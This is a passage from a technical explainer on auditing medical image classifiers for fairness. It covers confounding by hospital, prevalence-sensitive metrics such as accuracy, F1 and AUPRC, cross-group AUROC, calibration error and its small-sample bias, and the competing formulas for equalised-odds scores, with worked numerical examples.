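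The race groups came from the two hospitals in very different proportions. All 552 Hispanic patients in the test set were from Boston, as were 1,567 of the 2,082 Black patients, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients were from Stanford. Comparing Hispanic with Asian patients therefore largely means comparing Boston with Stanford. If a classifier had an AUROC of 0.90 for every race group in Boston and 0.84 for every race group at Stanford, the combined data would probably show a race gap of several points, even though neither hospital had one.

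Combining hospitals also makes the groups larger and the test more powerful, so some of the 40 gaps could be real race gaps that were too small to detect in one hospital. The median AUROC gap in the combined data was 0.059, no larger than in Boston alone. However, the researchers also tested the average of the two within-hospital gaps, which uses both sets of patients, and again found no significant gap in any classifier. This makes real gaps less likely but does not rule them out, because the test's median critical value was 0.066. Their advice to report each hospital separately seems sound either way.

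### Age, sex, skin and eyes

The results for age differed from those for race. The average age gap within hospitals was significant for AUROC in 64 of the 117 classifiers and for FPR in 116. The classifiers rank images more accurately for some age groups than for others, so new thresholds would not fully remove the gap.

One possible reason is that older patients without a particular finding often have other diseases that look like it on an X-ray. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) shows a similar trend in a model that predicts patients' outcomes. Across its age bands, the share of patients with the outcome rises from 27% to 60% while AUROC falls from 0.93 to 0.87. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so the trend must come from another difference between the age bands, such as how hard it is to distinguish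 patients who have the outcome from those who don't.

Age differences can also create gaps between groups defined by other attributes. Within hospitals, 59 classifiers had a significant AUROC gap between patients with different types of health insurance. None did when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients in the same age band, though the median critical value also rose to 0.107. Patients aged 60 or over supplied 81% of the images from patients with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and about 30% of those from patients with Medicaid and private insurance.

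AUROC rarely differed between the sexes. The exception was PadChest, the Spanish collection, where 8 of 54 classifiers had a significant gap. Seven of these eight detect an enlarged heart, and all seven had a higher AUROC on women's images, by 0.023 to 0.036.

In the skin and eye images, none of the 56 AUROC gaps was significant. Gaps in FPR and sensitivity by skin type, race and ethnicity weren't significant either, so this isn't a second example of equal ranking with unequal errors, at least for race. The groups were small, with only 689 skin images showing the two darkest skin types, and 422 Black and 244 Asian patients in the glaucoma test set. The median critical values for AUROC ranged from 0.074 to 0.097, so the results are weak evidence about whether such gaps exist. Age gaps in FPR were still large enough to detect, with medians of 32 points for skin lesions and 42 for glaucoma.

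### Two case studies with one toolbox

Sutariya and Petersen tested their *meval* toolbox on one chest X-ray model and one skin-lesion model. For the chest model they used MIMIC-CXR, kept one X-ray per patient, and built a test set of 1,757 images. They aimed for at least 35 positive examples of every label in each of the five largest race groups, so that no group would be too small to assess.

The race groups differed significantly in FPR for No finding, as in the 2021 underdiagnosis study, but not in AUROC. The ROC curves for Black and White patients were similar, but the shared threshold corresponded to a different point on each curve. A hospital could therefore reduce this underdiagnosis gap by changing thresholds, though again a modest difference in ranking accuracy could go undetected in a test set of this size.

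The skin-lesion model's accuracy differed significantly between patient subgroups in the ISIC images, but its AUROC did not. Sutariya and Petersen attribute most of the accuracy gaps to differences in the prevalence of malignant lesions between subgroups.

### Metrics that change with prevalence

Accuracy is the share of all calls that are correct. It combines a classifier's performance on patients with and without the finding, in proportion to how many there are of each:

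accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − FPR) × (1 − prevalence)

If a classifier's sensitivity and specificity differ from each other, its accuracy changes with prevalence even when both stay fixed. The F1 score also changes because it is calculated partly from PPV. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) changes too, because the curve plots PPV against sensitivity at every threshold.

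The table below shows the size of the effect for two groups that differ only in prevalence. Both groups have group A's bell curves from the first example, and the threshold is raised to 1.75.

| | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| FPR | 4% | 4% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 82% |
| PPV | 44% | 91% |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| AUPRC | 0.54 | 0.89 |

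The classifier has higher accuracy in the low-prevalence group but much higher F1 and AUPRC in the high-prevalence group. Accuracy falls as prevalence rises because the classifier misclassifies 40% of ill patients but only 4% of healthy ones. F1 rises because a larger share of the positive calls are correct. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 78% in both groups.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier for each of 30 medical image tasks and changed only the mix of classes in the test images. With unadjusted scores, accuracy changed by up to 0.18 and F1 by up to 0.46, while AUROC and balanced accuracy stayed stable. The study compared test sets, but the same arithmetic applies to patient groups with different mixes of classes.

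In the same audit, accuracy can be higher for one group and F1 higher for another. Liang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing Fairness Evaluation of Radiology AI Model*, trained a model to detect cardiovascular disease on lung-screening CT scans. White patients had higher accuracy (85% vs 83%) and AUROC (0.87 vs 0.85) than Black patients, but lower F1 (0.60 vs 0.70). The disease was more common among the Black patients in the test set, which helps explain the reversal, though the two groups may also have had different operating points.

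*BenchX* (2026), a benchmark for finding tumours on scans, reports markedly lower F1 for patients under 40 and notes that tumour prevalence varies between its subgroups. If tumours are rarer in younger patients, their F1 would be lower even for a classifier that detects tumours equally well at all ages. The benchmark also uses a "balanced" AUROC that gives images with and without tumours equal weight. This should differ from the ordinary AUROC only by sampling noise, because the ordinary AUROC already does not depend on prevalence.

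AUPRC is the most tempting of these metrics, because many researchers recommend it for rare findings. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, prefer it to AUROC on those grounds. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the recommendation and show how the two are related:

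AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR ÷ share of all images called positive)

Both formulas average over the images with the finding, using each image's score as the threshold. The second formula includes prevalence, which also affects the share of images called positive. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 in every group, but its AUPRC equals the group's prevalence.

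Because AUPRC rises with prevalence, some published gaps are hard to interpret. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025) measured bias in a chest X-ray model by the gap in AUPRC. Averaged over four findings, the gap was 8.7 points for race, 4.1 for age and 1.6 for sex. Prevalence in the data varied in much the same order. It was nearly equal in men and women and higher in older patients than in younger ones. The difference by race was largest for an enlarged heart, at 18.3% in Black patients and 11.5% in White patients. With group A's bell curves, that difference in prevalence alone would raise AUPRC from 0.69 to 0.77. Prevalence differed less by race for the other findings, so part of the race gap could still be real, but AUPRC can't show whether it is.

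Choosing between models by AUPRC can also create a gap. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly selected whichever change to the scores most improved the overall metric. Selecting by AUROC improved performance in both groups together, while selecting by AUPRC mostly improved it in the higher-prevalence group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, selecting by AUPRC also made the ranking worse in the other group. On real datasets, none of which contained images, the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence and closer to the simulated results when prevalence differed.

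For auditors who still want a precision-recall measure, Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox includes a rescaled version designed to remove the dependence on prevalence.

### Ranking one group's patients against another's

A group's AUROC compares each ill patient only with healthy patients from the same group. A hospital that sorts all patients into one queue also ranks ill patients from one group against healthy patients from the other, but neither group's AUROC includes these comparisons.

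Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a cross-group AUROC to measure them. It is the probability that a random patient with the finding from one group scores higher than a random patient without it from the other. There are two such values for each pair of groups, one in each direction, and the gap is the difference between them. For the shifted scores in the first example:

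| Patient with the finding | Patient without the finding | Probability of the correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group A | 0.921 |
| Group B | Group B | 0.921 |
| Group A | Group B | 0.856 |
| Group B | Group A | 0.961 |

An ill patient from group A ranks below a healthy patient from group B in 14% of such pairs, while an ill patient from group B ranks below a healthy patient from group A in 4%. The 0.5 shift, which within-group AUROC can't detect, therefore puts group A's patients at a disadvantage in a shared queue, even if no one sets a threshold.

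Real scores can show the same pattern. Kallus and Zhou fitted a model of heart-disease risk to clinical measurements, rather than images, from the Framingham study. AUROC was 0.768 within each sex. But the model ranked a man who developed heart disease above a woman who didn't 79.5% of the time, and a woman who developed it above a man who didn't 73.7% of the time. *FairPOT* (2025), a method for adjusting scores, measures fairness by the same cross-group gap.

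Three groups already give nine values, and the number grows quickly as groups are added. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose a single value per group. Their group-level AUROC uses every pair of one ill and one healthy patient in which at least one belongs to the group. They tested it on PREVENT, a US equation for predicting cardiovascular disease, with data from 166,088 patients. AUROC within groups was almost the same for Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients (0.781 and 0.777), but group-level AUROC was 0.710 for Hispanic patients and 0.785 for non-Hispanic patients.

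The single number can hide a group's disadvantage because it combines the two directions of each cross-group comparison. In the example with groups A and B, the group-level value is 0.913 for both groups if they have equal size and prevalence. The PREVENT results also depend on how the researchers define the outcome. Asian patients had the lowest group-level value of the three named race groups (0.710) when the outcome was only whether patients developed the disease, but the highest (0.840) when it also included how soon they developed it. It is therefore hard to tell from these values which group the equation serves worst.

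A cross-group gap isn't necessarily a fault in the scores either. Heart disease is more common in men, so an accurate model tends to give men higher scores, including many who stay healthy. Kallus and Zhou caution that when prevalence differs, treating the gap as unfair assumes that healthy patients from each group should face the same risk of being misranked. Whether one group's higher scores are justified depends on how often patients with a given score turn out to have the disease.

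## Calibration within each group

A classifier is calibrated within groups if a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk in every group, and likewise for every other score. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, write the condition as

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and every group g

where Y = 1 means that the finding is present, R is the score and G is the group.

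Calibration and ranking accuracy are independent. A classifier that gave every patient the prevalence of the finding in their group as a score would be perfectly calibrated within each group but have an AUROC of 0.5 in each. A classifier that gave 0.51 to every image with the finding and 0.49 to every image without it would have a perfect AUROC but be badly calibrated.

### The reliability curve and expected calibration error

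Few images share the same score, so auditors sort a group's images into bins by score. In each bin they compare the mean score with the observed frequency, the share of images with the finding. A reliability curve plots the observed frequency against the mean score. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, and points below it mean the scores overestimate the risk.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

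ECE = Σ (images in bin ÷ images in group) × |mean score − observed frequency|

Here is the calculation for an invented group of 200 images and three bins:

| Scores | Images | Mean score | Images with the finding | Observed frequency | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 120 | 0.10 | 18 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 50 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 30 | 0.80 | 23 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

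The first bin contributes 120/200 × 0.05 = 0.030, the second 50/200 × 0.10 = 0.025, and the third 30/200 × 0.033 = 0.005. These add up to an ECE of 0.06, so the scores are off by 6 percentage points on average. An auditor repeats this calculation for each group to find the gap between them.

### Over- or underestimated?

ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a group's risk is over- or underestimated. The simplest signed measure is the mean score minus the prevalence. In the example both are 0.305, so the difference is zero, because the low scores are too low, the others are too high, and the errors cancel. If a second group's scores were 0.06 too high in every bin, it would have the same ECE of 0.06, but its mean score would exceed its prevalence by 0.06. The ECE gap between the groups would be zero, although the classifier systematically overestimates risk only in the second.

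Petersen and colleagues also mention the calibration intercept, which is the constant that must be added to the log-odds of every score in a group to make the mean score equal the prevalence. A negative intercept means that the scores are too high. Sign conventions differ between papers, though. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) subtracts the predicted risk from the outcome, so a positive value there means underestimation. It also warns that a model can seem to overestimate risk when a high score leads to treatment that prevents the outcome. This matters more for predicting future events than for detecting a finding already on the image.

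A signed average can look perfect when overestimates and underestimates cancel, so it can't replace ECE. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, which used no images, the ratio of observed to expected events was 1.00 for Black, White, male and female patients, but the average absolute error was 0.015 for Black patients and between 0.008 and 0.012 for the other groups.

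In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) recalibrated two public chest X-ray classifiers for pleural effusion on NIH ChestX-ray14 images. They then sorted other images into "pockets" that were similar in the features that predict an effusion. Neither classifier had a detectable calibration error overall, but both underestimated the risk of effusion by 23 to 28 percentage points in a pocket with 3% of the images. Both also overestimated it by 5 to 8 points in a pocket made up almost entirely of anteroposterior views, which radiographers often take at the bedside when a patient is too ill to stand.

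Errors like these can create a gap between groups in two ways. One group may have more bedside images, where the classifier overestimates everyone's risk, or the classifier may score similar images from the two groups differently. Modenesi and colleagues distinguish these causes by comparing the groups within each pocket of similar images. They found no difference between women and men in the chest X-rays, but with one of their two sets of pockets, they had too little data to test 53% of the women's images and 41% of the men's.

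### How miscalibration moves the threshold

A hospital that acts on every score of 0.5 or more presumably means to act when the finding is at least as likely as not. If a group's scores overstate the odds twofold, a score of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) corresponds to true odds of 1 to 2, or a true risk of 0.33, so the hospital acts at a lower risk in this group than it intended. If the scores understate the odds twofold, the true odds at that score are 2 to 1, and the hospital acts only when the true risk is at least 0.67.

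| Threshold on the score | True risk if scores overstate the odds twofold | True risk if scores understate the odds twofold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5% | 18% |
| 0.20 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 67% |

In the invented example that compared threshold rules, group B had the lower scores. The scores overstated the odds of the finding by a factor of 1.65 in group A and understated them by the same factor in group B. With a shared threshold of 0.5, the classifier therefore flagged patients in group A once their true risk reached 38%, but flagged those in group B only once it reached 62%.

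For a single yes-or-no decision, only calibration near the threshold matters. In the three-bin example, a threshold of 0.5 falls in the bin with an error of 0.10, which is larger than the ECE of 0.06. An error of the same size among scores near 0.9 would raise ECE but change no decisions.

Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, argue that if a classifier is equally well calibrated for every group, a hospital can use one threshold for everyone and give false positives and false negatives the same relative weight in each group. Error rates can still differ between groups, and making them equal generally conflicts with calibration when prevalence differs.

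### Why small groups look worse calibrated

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated, and a bin holds 20 images that each have a true risk of 0.3. On average 6 of them will have the finding, but it could easily be 4 or 8, which gives an observed frequency of 0.2 or 0.4. Over many samples these errors would cancel, but ECE ignores their sign and counts each as 0.10. For a bin of n images with true risk r, the expected absolute error is about

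√(2/π) × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n)

Even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated, sampling noise can produce an average gap between predicted and observed rates of 0.08 in a bin of 20 images and 0.008 in a bin of 2,000. With ten such bins, a group of 200 images would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.08 and a group of 20,000 about 0.008, so the classifier would look ten times worse calibrated for the small group.

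Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this effect folding, because taking absolute values folds negative errors onto the positive side. It matters most when the true error is small. In one of their examples, a true error of 0.010 appears as 0.025 on average, and one of 0.045 as 0.047. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, also found the largest bias for perfectly calibrated models. So the better calibrated a classifier is, the more an ECE gap between a large and a small group reflects their sizes.

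### A skin-tone gap that vanished

Ricci Lara and colleagues found this problem in photographs of skin lesions. They trained a classifier to recognise malignant lesions in PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of 2,298 images, of which 1,494 have a recorded skin type. The collection has about 20 light-skinned cases for every dark-skinned one. They repeated the training and testing 25 times, splitting the patients differently each time.

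AUROC did not differ significantly between light and dark skin, but several calibration metrics, including ECE, seemed to favour light skin. When the researchers drew random subsets of the light-skinned images to match the number of dark-skinned ones, these calibration differences disappeared.

A smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect, so the researchers simulated a million scores with known true risks. When the simulated classifier was perfectly calibrated, ECE was clearly higher on a tenth of the test images than on all of them. This difference shrank as they made the calibration worse. The simulation supports their conclusion that the original gap was an artefact of sample size.

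A ratio of 20 to 1 implies only about 70 images of dark skin in the whole collection, and about 14 in a test set containing a fifth of the images. No calibration metric could detect a moderate error with so few images, so the result doesn't show that the classifier is equally well calibrated for dark skin.

For very small groups, Ricci Lara and colleagues suggest measuring how much recalibration helps. They fit a simple correction to the scores on separate images, apply it to the test images, and record the drop in the Brier score (the average squared difference between score and outcome) or in cross-entropy, a similar penalty for wrong probabilities. These measures depended little on sample size in the simulation. But the researchers fitted the correction to all skin types together, so it mostly reflects light skin and could miss an error that affects only dark skin.

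### Removing the sample-size bias

The bias is easier to remove from squared errors than from absolute ones. On average, the squared error in a bin equals the true squared error plus the sampling variance, which an auditor can estimate and subtract. In a bin of 20 images with a mean score of 0.30, of which 8 have the finding, the squared error is (0.40 − 0.30)² = 0.0100. The estimated variance is 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 19 = 0.0126, so the corrected value is slightly negative and gives no evidence of miscalibration. If the bin had the same mean score but held 2,000 images, 800 of them with the finding, the variance would be only 0.0001 and nearly all of the error would remain after the correction.

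*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that this correction also reduces the amount of data needed. An auditor who goes from 10 bins to 40 needs about four times as many images to keep the same precision without the correction, and about twice as many with it.

Petersen and colleagues combine the correction with an automatic choice of bins. They use the largest number of bins for which the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next and every bin has at least 10 images. Their debiased calibration error is the square root of the corrected average. They tested it on simulated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one case the true risk equalled the score, and in the other it equalled the score squared, so a score of 0.5 meant a risk of 0.25. Ordinary ECE with 15 bins was far too high in small samples, especially in the first case, where the scores were perfectly calibrated.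 The debiased metric had the least bias of those they compared.

A gap in a small group can remain after the correction, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss every such gap as an artefact. Petersen and colleagues applied their metric to a model that predicts depression from national registry data rather than images. The test set had about 160,000 people, with at least 2,000 in each group. Overall calibration was very good, with an error below 0.01, but some groups were still clearly worse calibrated than others, and these tended to be the smaller ones.

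In November 2026, Sadatsafavi and colleagues published corrections for absolute errors. They use the integrated calibration index, which resembles ECE but replaces the bins with a smooth curve. Their simplest method treats the observed error at each point of the curve as the true one, calculates how much taking absolute values would add to it, and subtracts that amount. This method corrects too little when the true error is near zero. Their "inversion" method solves for the true error that would, on average, produce the observed one. Each method can be applied point by point or as a single adjustment for the whole curve, so there are four versions.

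Inversion with a single adjustment usually removed the most bias. The researchers tested all four on a model that predicts death after a heart attack, using random samples of patients from the same trial:

| Average calibration error | 500 patients | 32,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.0130 | 0.0044 |
| Inversion, single adjustment | 0.0067 | 0.0039 |

The same model looks three times as badly calibrated in the small sample without a correction, and still 1.7 times as badly calibrated with one, so the correction alone isn't enough for comparing groups of very different sizes. In simulations with miscalibrated models, inversion reduced the average bias by 42% to 73%, depending on how the researchers drew the curve. It hardly reduced the typical error of a single estimate, and in one case increased it by 10%.

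### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Auditors usually divide the scores into bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals use it, still does this for each patient group. But scores are rarely spread evenly. With a rare finding, nearly all images may fall in the lowest bin, where errors in opposite directions cancel. The other bins then have too few images to show reliably how often the finding occurs. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains that using fewer bins hides more errors, while using more adds noise.

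Equal-count bins each hold the same number of images. In simulations based on common image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues found that these bins brought ECE closer to the true calibration error. They also proposed increasing the number of bins as long as the observed frequency keeps rising from one bin to the next, the rule that Petersen and colleagues adapted.

Tied scores can inflate the calibration error measured with equal-count bins. Some recalibration methods give many images the same score, and if a bin boundary falls within a tie, the order of the images in the file determines which bin each one joins. If the file lists images with the finding first, one bin gets most of them, and both bins look miscalibrated. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes such a case in software that detects faked videos. After the researchers fixed how they handled ties, each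 group's measured error fell by a factor of two to four, and all the significant calibration gaps between groups disappeared. The problem was worst in small groups.

The choice of bins doesn't always change the conclusions. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, computed ECE for 1,248 patient groups in synthetic health records. The average was 0.069 with ten equal-width bins and 0.076 with ten equal-count bins, and the two methods ranked the groups almost identically (a correlation of 0.96). Because the averages differ, an auditor shouldn't compare ECE values from studies that use different bins.

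Roy and colleagues also report the error in each group's worst bin, which averaged 0.341, about five times the ECE. They take this as a sign that ECE understates the worst errors. That may be true, but the worst bin is also the one most affected by chance. Their typical group had only about 300 test patients, so some bins probably held very few. In a bin of five patients with a true risk of 0.3, the error would average about 0.16 even under perfect calibration, and the error in the worst of several such bins would average more.

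### Melanoma classifiers with similar AUROC across groups

A model can have a higher AUROC for one group but better calibration for another. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) analysed a model for intensive-care patients that had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for the comparison group. Its calibration was worse for African American patients, and this outweighed the advantage in AUROC. The calibration difference was far larger in a public subsample than in the full data, so sample size may explain part of it.

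Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, looked for such disagreements in skin images. They tested a simple baseline classifier and the three best entries in the ISIC 2020 melanoma challenge, which ranked entries by AUROC. They ran all four on the challenge's images and on PROVE-AI, a New York cancer centre's image set that also records skin type.

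| | ISIC 2020 | PROVE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images (melanomas) | 10,982 (261) | 603 (95) |
| AUROC, winning entry | 0.949 | 0.850 |
| AUROC, second entry | 0.949 | 0.819 |
| AUROC, third entry | 0.953 | 0.704 |
| AUROC, baseline | 0.866 | 0.735 |
| Winning entry, women / men | 0.946 / 0.951 | 0.804 / 0.865 |
| Winning entry, younger / older | 0.942 / 0.951 | 0.853 / 0.833 |

("Younger" means under 50 in ISIC 2020 and under 65 in PROVE-AI.)

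On the ISIC images, the researchers compared women's AUROC with men's within each age band, and none of the eight differences was significant. On PROVE-AI, they compared the two palest skin types, I and II, within each sex and each age band. None of these 16 differences was significant either, though only 46 images showed type I. The closest to significance was the second entry's difference for men, with an AUROC of 0.93 for type I and 0.81 for type II (p = 0.09).

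In the paper's results, the winning entry's AUROC was higher for patients with skin type I than for those with type II in all four comparisons, and none of the differences was significant. The discussion section contradicts these results by stating that the entry ranked patients with type I significantly worse.

Dominique and colleagues tested for miscalibrated subgroups without using a fixed list of groups. They trained models that use age, sex, the lesion's location on the body and other information to predict where the true melanoma risk differs from the classifier's score. They checked these predictions on held-out images and compared the result with what chance would produce if the classifier were perfectly calibrated. To see which characteristics mattered, they shuffled each one in turn and measured how much the evidence of miscalibration weakened.

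The winning entry failed the tests for both overestimated and underestimated risk on both datasets. Apart from the score itself, age was the most important characteristic in all four tests. Sex ranked lower, and skin type was not a strong factor. So although the classifier ranks images about equally well for younger and older patients, the same score probably means a different risk at different ages.

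The contrast with AUROC is less firm than it looks, because the researchers never tested whether AUROC differed between age bands. The AUROC values in the table are close, but the PROVE-AI set is small. The calibration test also counted any departure from perfect calibration, and with 10,982 images it could detect errors too small to matter to a doctor.

The researchers conclude that the winning entry tends to overestimate risk on the ISIC images. The test supports this, with a statistic of 127 for overestimation and 8 for underestimation. They also cite the entry's many false positives, but this is weak evidence because they counted them at a threshold chosen to catch 95% of melanomas. Halving every score would also halve this threshold, leaving the number of false positives unchanged.

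The test doesn't measure how large the errors are or which ages they affect. Subtracting prevalence from the mean score in each age band would give a first estimate of both. Melanoma was present in 1.3% of the ISIC images from patients under 50 and 3.4% of those from older patients, so a calibrated classifier's mean score would have to be about 2.6 times as high for the older group.

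## Equalised-odds scores and what one number leaves out

Equalised odds concerns the decisions a classifier makes at a chosen threshold, whereas calibration concerns what its scores mean. Papers on medical imaging often reduce a classifier's departure from equalised odds to a single number and rank classifiers by it. There are several ways to calculate that number, and they don't always rank the same classifier first.

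### The condition and its weaker form

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalised odds as independence between the call and the group among people with the same true label. For a yes-or-no finding and any two groups a and b, this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

where Ŷ = 1 means that the classifier calls the image positive. The equation for y = 1 makes sensitivity equal, and the one for y = 0 makes FPR equal. On an ROC plot, the groups' operating points must coincide.

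Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that keeps only the equation for y = 1, so the points need only be at the same height. Hardt and colleagues had in mind decisions such as lending, where y = 1 is the good outcome and people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one. In chest X-rays, the effect of the condition depends on the label. For pneumonia, it equalises the share of cases missed in each group. For No finding, it equalises the share of healthy patients called healthy but does not limit the gap in underdiagnosis rate, which is an FPR for this label.

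A perfect classifier satisfies both conditions of equalised odds, whatever the prevalence in each group. Hardt and colleagues present this as an advantage over demographic parity, which requires the classifier to label the same share of each group positive. A perfect classifier cannot meet that requirement when prevalence differs between groups.

### One name, several formulas

Fairlearn, a Python library for auditing classifiers, reports the larger of the sensitivity gap and the FPR gap by default, and can report their mean instead. The R function described in yardstick's *Equalized odds* also takes the larger gap, but uses specificity instead of FPR, which gives the same result when gaps are measured as differences. *FairNN* (2020) and *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (2021) add the two gaps, so their scores can reach 2.

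Two imaging benchmarks use the mean gap but report it in opposite directions. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares large pretrained models on 17 medical imaging datasets. Its "EqOdds" is the mean gap, so 0 is best. *MEDFAIR* (Zong and colleagues) defines "EqOdd" only for attributes with two groups, as one minus the mean gap, so 1 is best. A classifier with gaps of 0.10 and 0 would score 0.05 in *FairMedFM* and 0.95 in *MEDFAIR*.

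With more than two groups, a score can use the worst pair, as *FairREAD* does. Its score is the largest gap in either error rate between any two intersectional groups, formed by crossing sex, age (under 60 or not) and race (White or not). The printed formula appears to contain an error. For images with the finding, it compares one group's false negative rate with another group's FPR instead of that group's false negative rate. As printed, it would give 0.20 to a classifier with a false negative rate of 30% and an FPR of 10% in every group, even though that classifier satisfies equalised odds. The researchers probably calculated the intended version, because they report 0.377. At a threshold of 0.5 their classifier called almost every image negative, so the printed formula would have given a score close to 1.

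*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) takes the largest gap across attributes as well as groups. Adding groups can raise this maximum but never lower it, so a score over eight intersectional groups isn't comparable with one for men and women. The widest sensitivity gap and the widest FPR gap may also be between different pairs of groups, in which case their mean doesn't describe any actual pair.

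Papers also use the same name for different measures. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses "EOD" for the larger of the two gaps, while *FairBalance* (2021) and *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) use it for the equal opportunity difference, which is based on sensitivity alone. Jin and colleagues use "Equal Opportunity" for gaps in accuracy, AUROC and the Dice score (the overlap between a predicted outline and the true one), rather than for the sensitivity gap that Hardt and colleagues defined.

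### How the formula can reverse a ranking

Suppose that one model has a sensitivity gap of 0.10 and no FPR gap, and another has a gap of 0.08 in both:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model with the better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity gap | 0.10 | 0.08 | Model 2 |
| FPR gap | 0 | 0.08 | Model 1 |
| Larger gap | 0.10 | 0.08 | Model 2 |
| Mean gap | 0.05 | 0.08 | Model 1 |
| Sum of gaps | 0.10 | 0.16 | Model 1 |

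The sum of the two gaps is twice their mean, so those two scores rank models identically. The mean is between half the larger gap and all of it, so the mean and the larger gap can rank two models differently only if the models' larger gaps differ by less than a factor of two. Many published comparisons are that close. In *FairREAD*, for example, the average scores of the six methods tested range from 0.129 to 0.173.

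Neither formula accounts for how many patients each gap affects. If each group has 1,000 patients and 50 of them are ill, Model 1's gaps mean 5 more missed cases in one group than in the other. Model 2's gaps mean 4 more missed cases and 76 more false alarms. Whether avoiding one missed case is worth 76 false alarms is a clinical question that can't be decided from the maximum or the mean.

Some scores use ratios instead of subtraction. Fairlearn has a ratio version in which 1 means equality. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, use

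1 − ½ × (lowest sensitivity ÷ highest sensitivity + lowest FPR ÷ highest FPR)

where 0 is best. Ratios exaggerate small differences between low rates. If sensitivity is equal in both groups, FPRs of 1% and 2% give a score of 0.25, while FPRs of 20% and 21% give 0.02. Replacing FPR with specificity matters here too, since 98% and 99% are nearly equal as a ratio. Kurian and colleagues also report a score built from sensitivity and specificity ratios. For their baseline classifier on eye scans, the average departure from equality is 0.354 with FPR and 0.126 with specificity, for the same calls on the same images.

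### Direction, and the kind of gap

Like any highest-minus-lowest gap, these scores don't show which group is worse off. For the "No finding" label in Glocker and colleagues' Boston results, the larger gap between Black and White patients is 0.06 and the mean gap is 0.055. Neither value would change if White patients had the higher underdiagnosis rate by the same margin.

The score also doesn't distinguish a less accurate classifier from a shifted operating point. In the invented example below, the reference group has a sensitivity of 80% and an FPR of 20%. Each of the four rows under it describes a possible second group whose sensitivity and FPR both differ from the reference group's by 10 points, so the larger gap and the mean gap are always 0.10.

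| | Sensitivity | FPR | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Signed mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.88 | |
| Fewer positive calls | 70% | 10% | 80% | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| More positive calls | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Worse on both rates | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.77 | 0 |
| Better on both rates | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.97 | 0 |

(The AUROC values assume bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier examples.)

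New thresholds could remove most of the gap in the second and third rows, but not in the fourth.

The last column shows the average odds difference from AIF360, another auditing library. It is the average of the signed differences in FPR and sensitivity. The documentation describes a value of 0 as equality of odds, but the value is also 0 when the classifier is plainly less accurate for one group, with lower sensitivity and an equally higher FPR. In a GitHub discussion of Fairlearn's own function, one of its developers was surprised that AIF360 let the differences cancel. *FairBalance* solves this problem by using the sensitivity difference alongside the average, since both can be zero only if the FPRs are also equal.

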